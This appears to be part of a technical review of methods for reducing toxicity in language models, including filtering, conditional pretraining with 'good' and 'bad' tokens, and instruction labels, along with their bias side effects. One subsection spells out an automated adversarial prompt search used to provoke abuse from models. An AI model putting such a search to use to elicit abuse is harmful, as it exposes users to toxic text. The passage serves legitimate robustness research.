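Further training on non-toxic text works in the same way, while steering methods such as PPLM apply the biased classifier each time the model generates text. Xu and colleagues expected models with control codes, such as CTRL, to inherit the bias too, but did not test one. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested existing methods for removing such biases from toxicity classifiers, which would be the obvious remedy, and found them of limited use for both dialect and identity terms.

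### Perplexity on matched texts

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a language model with perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 62 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely ones.

Xu and colleagues applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic. All four drew on the Civil Comments data. The output filter doesn't change the model's own probabilities, so they reported no separate perplexity for it.

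For the two dialects, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets from Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), who had selected 2,019 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAE. Crowd-workers translated each one into standard English. Native AAE speakers checked a sample of 156 pairs and judged that both tweets had the same meaning in 90% of them. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to separate toxic pairs from non-toxic ones, and also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. The table gives the model's perplexity on each set.

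| Model | Toxic WAE | Non-toxic WAE | Non-toxic AAE | Non-toxic, identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 70 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 222 | 156 | 540 | 425 |
| PPLM | 160 | 133 | 425 | 555 |
| GeDi | 202 | 95 | 328 | 384 |

Perplexity rose on the toxic tweets, as intended, but also on all the harmless ones. Part of that rise is probably unrelated to toxicity, because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets.

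The figures support the claim about dialect less strongly than Xu and colleagues suggest. They describe the increase in perplexity on AAE as disproportionately large, and the absolute gap between the dialects did grow, from 131 to between 233 and 384. But before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was 3.1 times that on WAE. Afterwards the ratio was 3.2 with PPLM and about 3.5 with the other two methods. The gap grew mostly because perplexity rose by a similar factor for both dialects.

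The ratio grew much more when Xu and colleagues made GeDi stronger, from 3.1 without detoxification to 384.5 at the strongest setting they plotted. The table uses a very weak setting, 0.3, because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity almost infinite. At such extremes, a few tokens with a probability near zero can dominate the result, so 384.5 is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its practical size.

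Perplexity rose more on tweets that mentioned minority identities than on tweets in minority dialect. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, compared with 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets. All three methods raised perplexity by a larger factor on these harmless identity tweets than on toxic WAE tweets. However, the identity tweets had no matched versions without the identity terms, so differences in topic or style may account for some of the effect.

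Even the matched pairs differ in more than grammar. Groenwold and colleagues told their translators to replace the n-word but keep other explicit language, so some AAE tweets contain a word that a detoxified model avoids, while their WAE translations do not.

Xu and colleagues also asked crowd-workers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from unchanged GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text but did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in AAE. Raters preferred GeDi to GPT-2 for staying on topic only half as often with AAE prompts as with WAE prompts. Given the AAE version of a story about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, the model further trained on non-toxic text began writing about wearing a dress in one's sixties.

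This is more direct evidence of harm to users than perplexity, because people who write in AAE would receive worse replies. However, it comes from few prompts, and raters who don't speak AAE may misjudge text in it. AAE speakers were also getting worse results before any detoxification. When Groenwold and colleagues had raters compare the quality of unchanged GPT-2's continuations of each pair, 54.5% preferred the continuation of the standard English text and 32.8% preferred that of the AAE text.

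### Filtering the pretraining data

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 after it had already learned from toxic text. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, instead removed such text before pretraining. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after deleting every document above a chosen Perspective score. The table shows results for three thresholds. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 11%. LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts a word from a long stretch of earlier text.

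| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

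The mildest filter reduced toxicity considerably and only slightly worsened performance on clean text. The strictest filter reduced toxicity further, but raised the model's overall loss to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

These thresholds are far lower than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for content moderation. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, partly because its creators had already removed pages containing words from a list of profanities and slurs. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, and fewer than one in a hundred of those scored 0.5 or more. Among the documents removed at a threshold of 0.2, about one in 25 did. The study shows the effect of discarding large amounts of mildly suspect text, and a filter at 0.5 might do much less damage.

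To find out which groups filtering harmed most, Welbl and colleagues compared each filtered model's loss with the unfiltered model's loss on the same texts. Filtering introduced some biases that the original model did not have. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model did almost equally well for women and men (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised loss more for women. It also raised loss more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans, and most for Hispanic Americans, the group whose sentences the unfiltered model had predicted best.

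Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, and filtering raised the AAE loss more. The two sets of tweets were not matched for content, and Perspective rated more of the AAE tweets as toxic, so swearing may explain part of the extra loss. This objection applies less to Xu and colleagues' non-toxic pairs.

Loss can also hide bias, as Welbl and colleagues show with a short proof. Suppose a filter checks each finished text $x$ and accepts it with probability $c(x)$, which is never below some small number $\epsilon$. The filtered model then writes $x$ with probability $p(x)\,c(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the average acceptance rate. Because $Z$ is at most 1, this probability is at least $\epsilon\, p(x)$, and for a text of $n$ tokens

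$$\text{increase in loss per token} \;\le\; \frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and 100 tokens, the loss on texts about female actors can rise by at most 0.18, even if a filter rejects practically all of them. The strictest training filter raised the loss on clean documents by about as much. The proof covers filters on a model's output, but Welbl and colleagues argue that removing training documents can have a similar effect. A large rise in loss for one group is evidence of bias, but a filter can be biased even if the rise is small.

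### Human ratings of detoxified text

Welbl and colleagues had people rate the toxicity of 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters per continuation. Each model's average rating fell roughly in line with its Perspective score, so the methods reduced toxicity. For individual texts, however, the correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores fell from 0.49 for the unfiltered model to 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one. It dropped to 0.17 when a second classifier also screened that model's output, but returned to 0.49 when PPLM was added as well.

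Raters disagreed with Perspective mostly on texts it gave high scores. When a model had been strongly detoxified, raters found most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. One described a beer (0.90) and another advertised a course in double bass and bassoon (0.95). Few real insults were left, so most of the texts the classifier flagged were mistakes. For texts scoring below 0.25, raters agreed with the scores more for the strictly filtered model than for the unfiltered one.

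Those mistakes often involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear. Lowering this model's toxicity score further would partly mean stopping it from using the word.

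Perspective's scores and human ratings also disagreed about dialect. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability was 72% after AAE and 59% after WAE. Strict filtering lowered these figures to 22% and 14%. Human raters saw almost no difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. Each average comes from only 100 texts, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. But if the raters are right, the gap in Perspective's scores is a classifier error, and a developer who filters more strictly to close it will remove still more AAE.

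## Pretraining with "good" and "bad" tokens, 2023

Quark had shown that control tokens could greatly reduce toxicity, but it labelled only text that the model had written. Filtering web text before pretraining also reduced toxicity, but it made models less capable and disadvantaged minority groups. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues tried to get the benefit of filtering without deleting any text. They trained small language models from scratch on text in which almost every sentence carried a "good" or "bad" token based on its toxicity score, then compared the result with standard pretraining and with four other ways of using the scores.

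They had two reasons for keeping the toxic text and labelling it early. Filtering leaves less data, with less variety, which weakens the model. Waiting until after pretraining means the model learns to write abuse and then has to unlearn it, and earlier studies had found that large models are slow to forget their training data.

### How the labels worked

The training data was a sample of 1.95 million documents, or 3.32 billion tokens, from the Pile, a large public text collection. The procedure ran as follows:

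1. A program splits each document into sentences.
2. Detoxify, in its "unbiased" version, gives each sentence a toxicity score from 0 to 1.
3. The "good" token goes in front of a sentence that scores 0.00056 or less, and the "bad" token in front of any other.
4. A random 1% of sentences get no token.
5. A model with random starting weights trains on this text by ordinary next-token prediction.
6. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" token and sets the probability of both tokens to zero from then on, so that the model writes only ordinary words.

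Detoxify was trained mainly on short comments, so Korbak and colleagues scored single sentences. They found that the tokens worked substantially better when they labeled sentences rather than whole documents, as most earlier work had done. This supports the suspicion that labeling whole documents made Gehman and colleagues' 2020 toxicity tokens less effective.

Korbak and colleagues set an extremely strict threshold for "good". In a discussion below their summary of the paper, they wrote that they labeled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good" and the other 95% "bad". A score of 0.001 was enough for a "bad" label, so most "bad" sentences were harmless. By Bayes' rule, a model that learned these labels perfectly would write each "good" sentence 20 times (1/0.05) as often after the "good" token as without it. In the 2020 test, where nearly every document counted as non-toxic, this factor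 was probably about 1.02.

Such a strict filter would leave little to train on. If "good" sentences are of average length, they total about 170 million tokens, and a developer who deleted everything else would have to repeat them 20 times to fill the same training run. With labels, the model can also train on the other 95%.

The strict threshold also made "bad" a weak label. By the same rule, a perfect model would write a "bad" sentence only 1.05 times as often after the "bad" token as without it, so its output would be close to ordinary web text. Korbak and colleagues said their models tended to write toxic text after "bad", though not always. They had not systematically compared the models' abilities after the two tokens.

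A model trained this way also learns to predict the labels. After it finishes a sentence, the next token it predicts is another label, which was usually "bad" in the training data. Blocking both tokens during generation stops the model from switching to "bad" partway through a text, but it also leaves the second and later sentences without a label, which was rare in training.

One of Korbak and colleagues' capability tests measured how well the model predicted GPT-3's output, which has no labels between sentences. They suspected that a model used to seeing a token before every sentence would do worse on this test merely because the tokens were missing, so they left 1% of the training sentences unlabelled to give it some practice. This slightly improved the result and made almost no difference to toxicity.

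The model treats the tokens as arbitrary new vocabulary items, so their names make no difference. In the published settings of one training run, *angry kilby*, the tokens are named "aligned" and "misaligned", and the threshold and the unlabelled 1% are the same.

### Four other ways to use the scores

All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. That is about the right amount of text for a model this size under a widely used rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the Detoxify score of sentence $x^i$, and $x^{<i}$ is the text before it.

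**Filtering** kept only documents whose sentences had an average score below 0.00078. According to Korbak and colleagues, this left the best quarter of the documents, and the model trained on each about four times.

**Unlikelihood training** used every document but reversed the lesson for sentences above a threshold $t$, again 0.00078. It maximised

$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \le t} \log \pi(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\, s_i > t} \sum_j \log\big(1 - \pi(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\big)$$

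with $\alpha = 1$. The first sum is standard training on the low-scoring sentences. The second lowers the probability of each token in the other sentences. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 contributes a penalty of 2.3, and one at 0.01 a penalty of only 0.01, so the method pushes hardest against whatever the model predicts most confidently. At such a low threshold, most of the penalised sentences are harmless, and their most predictable tokens are ordinary grammar and common phrases. This probably explains much of the damage that unlikelihood training did to the model's general ability.

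**Reward-weighted regression** counted each sentence according to its score, maximising

$$\sum_i e^{-s_i/\beta} \, \log \pi(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Korbak and colleagues settled on $\beta = 1$ for toxicity. A sentence with a score of 0 then has a weight of 1, and one with the highest possible score still has a weight of 0.37. Even perfect training would therefore leave the worst sentences at roughly a third of their usual frequency, which is consistent with the method's slight reduction in toxicity.

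**Advantage-weighted regression** is similar, but the weight depends on how far a sentence's reward, $-s_i$, is above or below a predicted reward. A second output of the model learns to make this prediction from the text so far. An insult loses less weight in a hostile exchange, where the model predicts a lower reward, than in a recipe. Both regression methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and the resulting rewards.

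### Toxicity and capability

To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaged their Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold drop. If every text scored either 0 or 1, that would mean about 58 toxic texts after standard pretraining and 4 or 5 after conditional training. Scores for the worst samples, such as the highest score in 25, fell about tenfold.

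Both averages are low compared with the figures from RealToxicityPrompts because they cover ordinary samples generated without a prompt. The researchers also used sampling settings that favour likely words, which makes rare kinds of text even rarer. The ratio between the two scores is therefore more informative than their absolute size.

The labelled model's output was slightly more toxic than its "good" training sentences, which all scored 0.00056 or less. The model's average score was twice that. Some of the gap may come from scoring each sample as a whole instead of sentence by sentence. The rest would come from the influence of the "bad" text, or from rising toxicity in later sentences, which had no token of their own.

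Conditional training and filtering both lowered toxicity steadily throughout pretraining, with no clear sign of levelling off, so Korbak and colleagues expected more data to lower it further. Conditional training reached the lowest toxicity of the five methods. Filtering did nearly as well, unlikelihood training also had a large effect, and the two regression methods had little effect.

For a general measure of capability, the researchers compared each model with GPT-3. They drew 4,096 texts $x_i$ from GPT-3 and computed

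$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}}, \pi) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)}$$

which is lower when the model $\pi$ gives those texts probabilities closer to GPT-3's. On the toxicity task, conditional training came closest to GPT-3 of the five methods. The measure is imperfect, because GPT-3 had itself learned by standard pretraining and any model that avoids part of the web will differ from it.

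Results were similar on tests of specific abilities. On LAMBADA, the word-prediction test used by Welbl and colleagues, conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pretraining. The other four methods did worse, with unlikelihood training doing very badly. Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average scores for models trained to avoid toxicity and for a second set trained to avoid personal data such as email addresses. The batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update.

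| Method | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity | Batch size, personal data | GLUE, personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 64 | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 64 | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 1,024 | 66.0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 1,024 | 58.2 | 64 | 70.1 |

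For comparison, OpenAI's own GPT-2 of the same size scored 76.0, and a model with no pretraining scored 53.4.

Conditional training on the toxicity task lowers scores by 0.7 points, about as much as they vary between repeated fine-tuning runs. The researchers repeated only the fine-tuning, so the table can't show how much scores would vary with repeated pretraining.

Conditional training's advantage over filtering is just as small, and nearly all of it comes from one task. On judging grammatical acceptability, conditional training scored 33.4 and filtering scored 29.9. Filtering did better on five of the eight tasks, and without the grammar task the two averages are nearly equal. This is weaker support for keeping toxic text than the paper's overall conclusion suggests, since a model that saw only a quarter of the documents, four times each, did almost as well on GLUE as one that saw all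 of them. The LAMBADA results are better evidence for labels, and they agree with Welbl and colleagues' finding that strict filtering badly hurt LAMBADA accuracy.

The regression methods' low scores on the toxicity task may be due mostly to batch size rather than to how they treat toxic text. They used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they made a sixteenth as many updates from the same amount of text. On the personal-data task, where they used the usual batch size, both came much closer to standard pretraining. Korbak and colleagues reasonably chose each method's batch size by its training loss, but the result is a poor test of whether weighting sentences by toxicity harms a model.

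Conditional training made the output somewhat less varied. Across 2,048 samples, the conditionally trained model used a narrower range of words than the standard model, as one would expect from a model that imitates 5% of its sentences. Within a single text, though, it repeated itself about as little as the standard model did.

Conditional training had no such advantage on the third task, Python code. The researchers labelled each line of 1.5 million Python files by whether it broke the rules of PEP8, the standard style guide. Filtering produced fewer style violations than conditional training. It also did better on HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model writes short programs and automatic tests check whether they work. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, filtering was the only one of the five methods that matched standard pretraining. But when Korbak and colleagues measured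 capability by similarity to a stronger code model, filtering had the largest penalty of the five. The two measures give conflicting results, so it is unclear how much a good result on the similarity measure shows about the capability of the toxicity models.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

Most developers train a model on unlabelled text and try to correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with early labelling, Korbak and colleagues took the standard model after 50% and after 90% of its training and used each of the five methods on the remaining data. The late-labelled models were therefore trained on the same text, in the same order, as the model with labels from the start.

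Using labels from the start of training gave lower toxicity than using them only for the last 50% or the last 10%, and the gap was wider for the last 10%. The paper plots the toxicity scores without listing them, but it does give figures for personal data. The average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The paper describes the last of these runs as 3.3 billion tokens long, evidently a mistake for 330 million. Hostile prompts also drew unwanted text more easily from the models with late labels.

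Korbak and colleagues proposed the Fresh Start Hypothesis, that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour, but said they did not have strong evidence for it. Their experiment can't provide strong evidence because the model with labels from the start also saw more labelled text. It trained on 3.32 billion labelled tokens, while the others trained on 1.66 billion and about 330 million. Since toxicity kept falling as labelled training went on, this difference could explain some or all of the gap. A fairer test would give two models the same number of labelled tokens, one early in training and the other late, with unlabelled text for the rest.

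Adding the two new tokens to the late-labelled models, which were already trained, also made them temporarily worse. Both behaviour and capability dropped notably over the first 100 million tokens of further training, almost a third of the shorter run. The models with early labels had the whole of training to recover from any such problem.

The practical point still holds because developers usually devote far less than 10% of training to fine-tuning (Korbak and colleagues cite figures between 0.1% and 1.6%), so late labels would normally be applied to even less text than they were here. But the comparison covers only late training on the same kind of web text. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a chatbot on human judgments, but left it out because they could not get competitive results. They did not expect labels in pretraining to produce a finished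 assistant as efficiently as reinforcement learning does, but suggested that labels could reduce how much of it a developer needs. Experiments with harm tags in 2025 and 2026 revisit labels added only in fine-tuning.

### Prompts written to provoke abuse

Text written without a prompt is an easy test, as the earlier results for CTRL's Wikipedia code had shown. Korbak and colleagues therefore set up an automatic adversary, a language model that kept looking for prompts to make the target model write insults. The search began with a pool of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and repeated three steps:

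1. The target model writes 512 continuations of each new prompt, and the prompt's score $u$ is their average toxicity.
2. The program draws four prompts from the pool, with a probability proportional to $e^{u/0.1}$, so that successful prompts come up more often.
3. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, reads these four as examples and writes 20 more, which join the pool.

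The search ran for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each model.

After ten rounds, conditional training still produced up to ten times less toxicity than standard pretraining. The best prompts against the standard model were plain strings of abuse, which drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96. The best prompt against the labelled model, an unfinished quotation that began with an insult, reached only 0.16.

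But toxicity kept rising from round to round with every method and had not levelled off by the tenth. The adversary saw only the target's output, so a determined user could run the same kind of search. The result shows that labels make abuse harder to provoke, but not how high toxicity would go in a longer search.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified account of prediction that helps explain why a prompt can weaken a label. In this account, an unlabelled model estimates from the words so far what kind of text it is processing, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum post. Its next-token prediction is an average of its predictions for each kind of text, weighted by how likely each kind is.

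A language model infers from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing, and a few hostile sentences are enough to make "hostile forum post" the most likely kind. A label that names the kind of text directly removes the need for this inference. In Korbak and colleagues' test, however, the "good" token came before the prompt, not between the prompt and the reply. In training, the token had described only the sentence right after it. An abusive prompt after "good" contradicts the label, a combination that almost never occurred in training. For the sentences that follow, the model has to infer the kind of text from the hostile context.

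Unlikelihood training resisted these prompts much better than conditional training. The most effective prompt against it produced an average toxicity of 0.008, a twentieth of the figure for the conditionally trained model. This is consistent with how the methods work, since conditional training teaches the model to write hostile sentences well and relies on a token to prevent them, whereas unlikelihood training lowers their probability in every context. But unlikelihood training also led to the very low LAMBADA accuracy and a loss of 3.3 points on GLUE, and it was the least robust of all the methods on personal data.

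The search may make the more robust models look safer than they are. Against the standard model, a prompt with a score of 0.96 was almost 15,000 times as likely to be used as an example as one with a score of zero ($e^{9.6}$), so the adversary quickly learned what worked. Against the labelled model, the best prompt was only about 5 times as likely to be used ($e^{1.6}$). Against the model trained with unlikelihood, which looked safest, the ratio was only 1.08, so the adversary chose its examples almost at random. That model was also unusually robust on a fixed set of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, so its lead is real, but a search that adjusted to low scores might have found more weaknesses in both it and the labelled model.

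### One classifier as labeller and judge

Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to pick the "good" sentences and to score the trained models' output, including their replies to the adversary. This is the circular evaluation that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. Korbak and colleagues did not check the output's toxicity with a second classifier or human raters.

How much this matters depends on how often Detoxify mistakes a truly toxic sentence for one of the safest. After perfect training, the change in the true rate of toxic sentences would be

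$$\frac{p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{good})}{p(\text{toxic})} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid \text{toxic})}{p(\text{good})}$$

With 5% of sentences labelled "good", toxicity can truly fall thirteenfold only if no more than 0.4% of toxic sentences get that label. If 2% did, toxicity would fall by only 60%, although the drop measured with Detoxify could still be far larger. Nobody has measured how often toxic sentences in the Pile are mislabelled this way, and the rate could well be higher for sarcasm and coded slurs than for open abuse.

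The strict threshold gives some protection against labeling veiled insults "good", since any Detoxify score above the lowest 5% gets a "bad" label. With a threshold of 0.5, an insult that scored 0.4 would have counted as good. But the lowest-scoring 5% may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to civility. If dry, technical sentences get the lowest scores, for instance, the model can lower its average toxicity score by writing about dull subjects. The narrower range of words in its output would be consistent with this.

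Earlier research offers some reassurance about the direction of the result, because human raters confirmed that filtering with Perspective made Welbl and colleagues' models less toxic on average. Welbl and colleagues also used a different classifier to screen their models' output, so that Perspective would not both filter that text and grade it. Korbak and colleagues could easily have taken the same precaution by scoring the same 4,096 texts with Perspective, though human ratings would have been a more independent check.

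Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training exploits a classifier's mistakes less than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever text earns the highest reward, so it can drift towards strange text that the classifier wrongly scores highly. A model with a "good" token learns to imitate human-written sentences from the best-scoring part of the data, and its training doesn't favour scores further above the threshold. The model also can't influence its own training data, whereas Quark's repeated rounds of selection could keep favouring the same blind spot. The argument is good, but Korbak and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and didn't test it. It also covers only new mistakes that training might discover, not the insults in the Pile that Detoxify already misses.

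Even a better classifier would reduce each sentence to one number. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists this as an open problem with the approach. He notes that raters in two studies of human feedback agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, which makes it doubtful that there is one correct score to learn. He suggests training on several views of what people want instead of a single average.

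The objection doesn't apply to the finding that labels reduce capability only slightly, because LAMBADA, GLUE and HumanEval don't depend on Detoxify. It also weakens the comparison between early and late labels less than it weakens the thirteenfold figure, since Detoxify's blind spots affected both sides of that comparison.

### From 124 million parameters to current models

The models in these experiments were tiny by today's standards. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, two open models that Castillo and colleagues use for comparison, now count as small, but they have about 24 times as many parameters and were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as much text. Korbak and colleagues called their own three tasks toy tasks. Their models were also base models that only continued text, while nearly everyone now uses models with instruction and safety training.

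Nobody seems to have directly replicated the five-way comparison at a larger scale. The closest early case is PaLM 2, a large model Google released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite it as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. Outsiders can learn little from it because Google's report does not describe the method in enough detail, as *Dolma* (2024) points out in a review of how developers document their training data. The report also omits the toxicity threshold and the unit of text that Perspective scored.

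In 2026, Castillo and colleagues built on the "good" and "bad" tokens by replacing them with hundreds of labels for the content of the upcoming passage. They used models of 400 million and 3 billion parameters, with 844 labels in the larger one, and fed in the labels through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. They tested whether the labels could make the model write about a chosen concept, and whether an adversarial prompt could then stop it. Another language model, trained to write such prompts, succeeded for only 2 of 37 concepts. It succeeded for 21 of 47 against a comparable model that had learned to follow written instructions only in fine-tuning.

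This result gives some support to the idea that labels from pretraining can hold up against a prompt in a larger model. However, Castillo and colleagues did not test toxicity, and the separate channel may account for much of the result. The effect on capability is also unclear. The labelled model scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 38.6% for the comparable model, but the researchers attribute the difference to repeating their training data nearly ten times.

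Scale could favour either labels or filtering. Korbak and colleagues point to evidence that larger models are more resistant to forgetting, which would make early labels more valuable relative to late correction. But that resistance would also favour never showing the model toxic text at all. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, over a hundredfold range of size. They were removing medical knowledge rather than toxic text, so the finding may not transfer. Still, the results for conditional training and filtering were so close at 124 million parameters that a modest change with scale could reverse their order.

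Labelling should take a smaller share of the computing power for larger models. In these experiments the classifier was as large as the language model, so scoring the text must have taken a noticeable share. The same classifier would add almost nothing to the computing power needed to train a model a thousand times its size. Richer labels can still require a lot of computation, however. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train their 3-billion-parameter model without repetition would take about half as much computing power as pretraining.

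## Toxicity scores and written instructions in pretraining data, 2023

Korbak and colleagues put a reserved token in front of almost every sentence. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA applied the idea more loosely in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They wrote their labels in ordinary words, put them in front of much longer pieces of text, and left most of the training data unlabelled. They also worked at a larger scale, with models of 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters and up to about 300 billion training tokens, some 90 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used.

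### How MEDA and INST label the data

The NVIDIA researchers tested two kinds of label. MEDA, short for metadata, gives a toxicity score, such as "toxicity: 0.1". INST, short for instruction, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:". The procedure is otherwise the same:

1. A program cuts the training text into samples of 2,000 tokens.
2. Perspective gives each sample a toxicity score.
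3. If the score is 0.5 or more, the program adds the toxic label with a probability of 90%.
4. If the score is below 0.1, it adds the non-toxic label with a probability of 50% for MEDA and 90% for INST.
5. All other samples stay as they are.
6. A model with random starting weights trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.

Only 4.14% of the samples scored 0.5 or more, and 34.59% scored below 0.1. The random step therefore produced these shares:

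| | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic label | "toxicity: 0.5" | "This is a toxic post. Post:" or similar |
| Non-toxic label | "toxicity: 0.1" | "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" or similar |
| Samples labelled toxic | 3.73% | 3.73% |
| Samples labelled non-toxic | 17.3% | 31.13% |
| Samples without a label | about 79% | about 65% |

For INST, the program picked the instruction's wording at random from a short list. One wording for non-toxic text asked the model to complete the text "in a respectable manner". Some toxic and some clean samples had no label, so that the model would also learn from text in its usual form.

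Prabhumoye and colleagues scored the samples directly because a document's toxicity score is a poor guide to the toxicity of its parts. In a test on ten documents, one text of about 10,000 characters scored 0.09 as a whole, but its 2,000-character pieces averaged 0.21 and its 5,000-character pieces averaged 0.24. The ranking of the ten documents by toxicity also changed with the size of the pieces.

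The share of toxic samples ranged from 18% in a collection of books to 0.1% in a set of medical research abstracts. Code, Wikipedia and scientific papers all had less than 1%. The labels therefore probably reflect genre as well as toxicity, and a model given the non-toxic label may produce less toxic text partly because it writes more like a technical document.

### Toxicity with and without the label

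The researchers tested the models on all of the roughly 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, both toxic and non-toxic. They compared MEDA and INST with standard pretraining and with a filter that replaced every sample scoring 0.5 or more with a non-toxic one, so that all the models trained on the same amount of text. They tested the labelled models with plain prompts and again with the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. The table gives toxicity probability.

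| Parameters, training samples | Standard pretraining | Filtering | MEDA, plain prompt | MEDA, labelled prompt | INST, plain prompt | INST, labelled prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 96 million | 36% | 29% | 31% | 18% | 33% | 15% |
| 357 million, 150 million | 35% | 30% | 31% | 17% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion, 96 million | 37% | 30% | 33% | 16% | 34% | 15% |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million | 37% | 31% | 34% | 16% | 34% | 14% |
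| 8.3 billion, 150 million | 35% | 28% | – | – | 30% | 11% |

Across the four smaller models, INST with a labelled prompt cut toxicity probability by an average of 61%, MEDA by 54% and filtering by 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters, INST cut it by 69.5% and filtering by 19.6%. Expected maximum toxicity fell less, by 29% with INST and 8% with filtering in the smaller models.

Nearly all of the benefit depends on including the label in the prompt. Without it, INST reduced toxicity probability in the smaller models by only 8% and MEDA reduced it by 11%, both less than filtering did.

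The composition of the unlabelled text probably explains both the small benefit and the difference between MEDA and INST. Labelling removes 90% of the toxic samples from the unlabelled text, so only about 0.6% of what remains is toxic, compared with 4.14% of the whole corpus. But INST also removes 90% of the cleanest samples, which make up 35% of the whole corpus and only 5% of INST's unlabelled text. A model that has learned to treat a plain prompt as unlabelled text will therefore mostly imitate samples from the middle of the toxicity scale. MEDA leaves more clean text unlabelled (22%), and its models were slightly less toxic with plain prompts.

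Prabhumoye and colleagues reported no test of the standard or filtered models with the words "This is a non-toxic post" in the prompt. A model with standard pretraining might also write more politely after these words because of their ordinary meaning, so the 61% includes any such effect. MEDA suggests that this effect is small, since "toxicity: 0.1" would mean little to a model that had not been trained on it.

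### A strict label and a loose filter

The filter was much more lenient than the non-toxic label. It removed only the most toxic 4.14% of samples, so a model that had learned perfectly would write each remaining kind of sample 1.04 times as often as before (1/0.959). The non-toxic label marks only samples that score below 0.1, about a third of the data, and a perfect model would write those 2.9 times as often after the label (1/0.346). In 2020, Gehman and colleagues had compared a loose label with a very strict filter, and the filter worked much better. Here the label was stricter than the filter and worked better.

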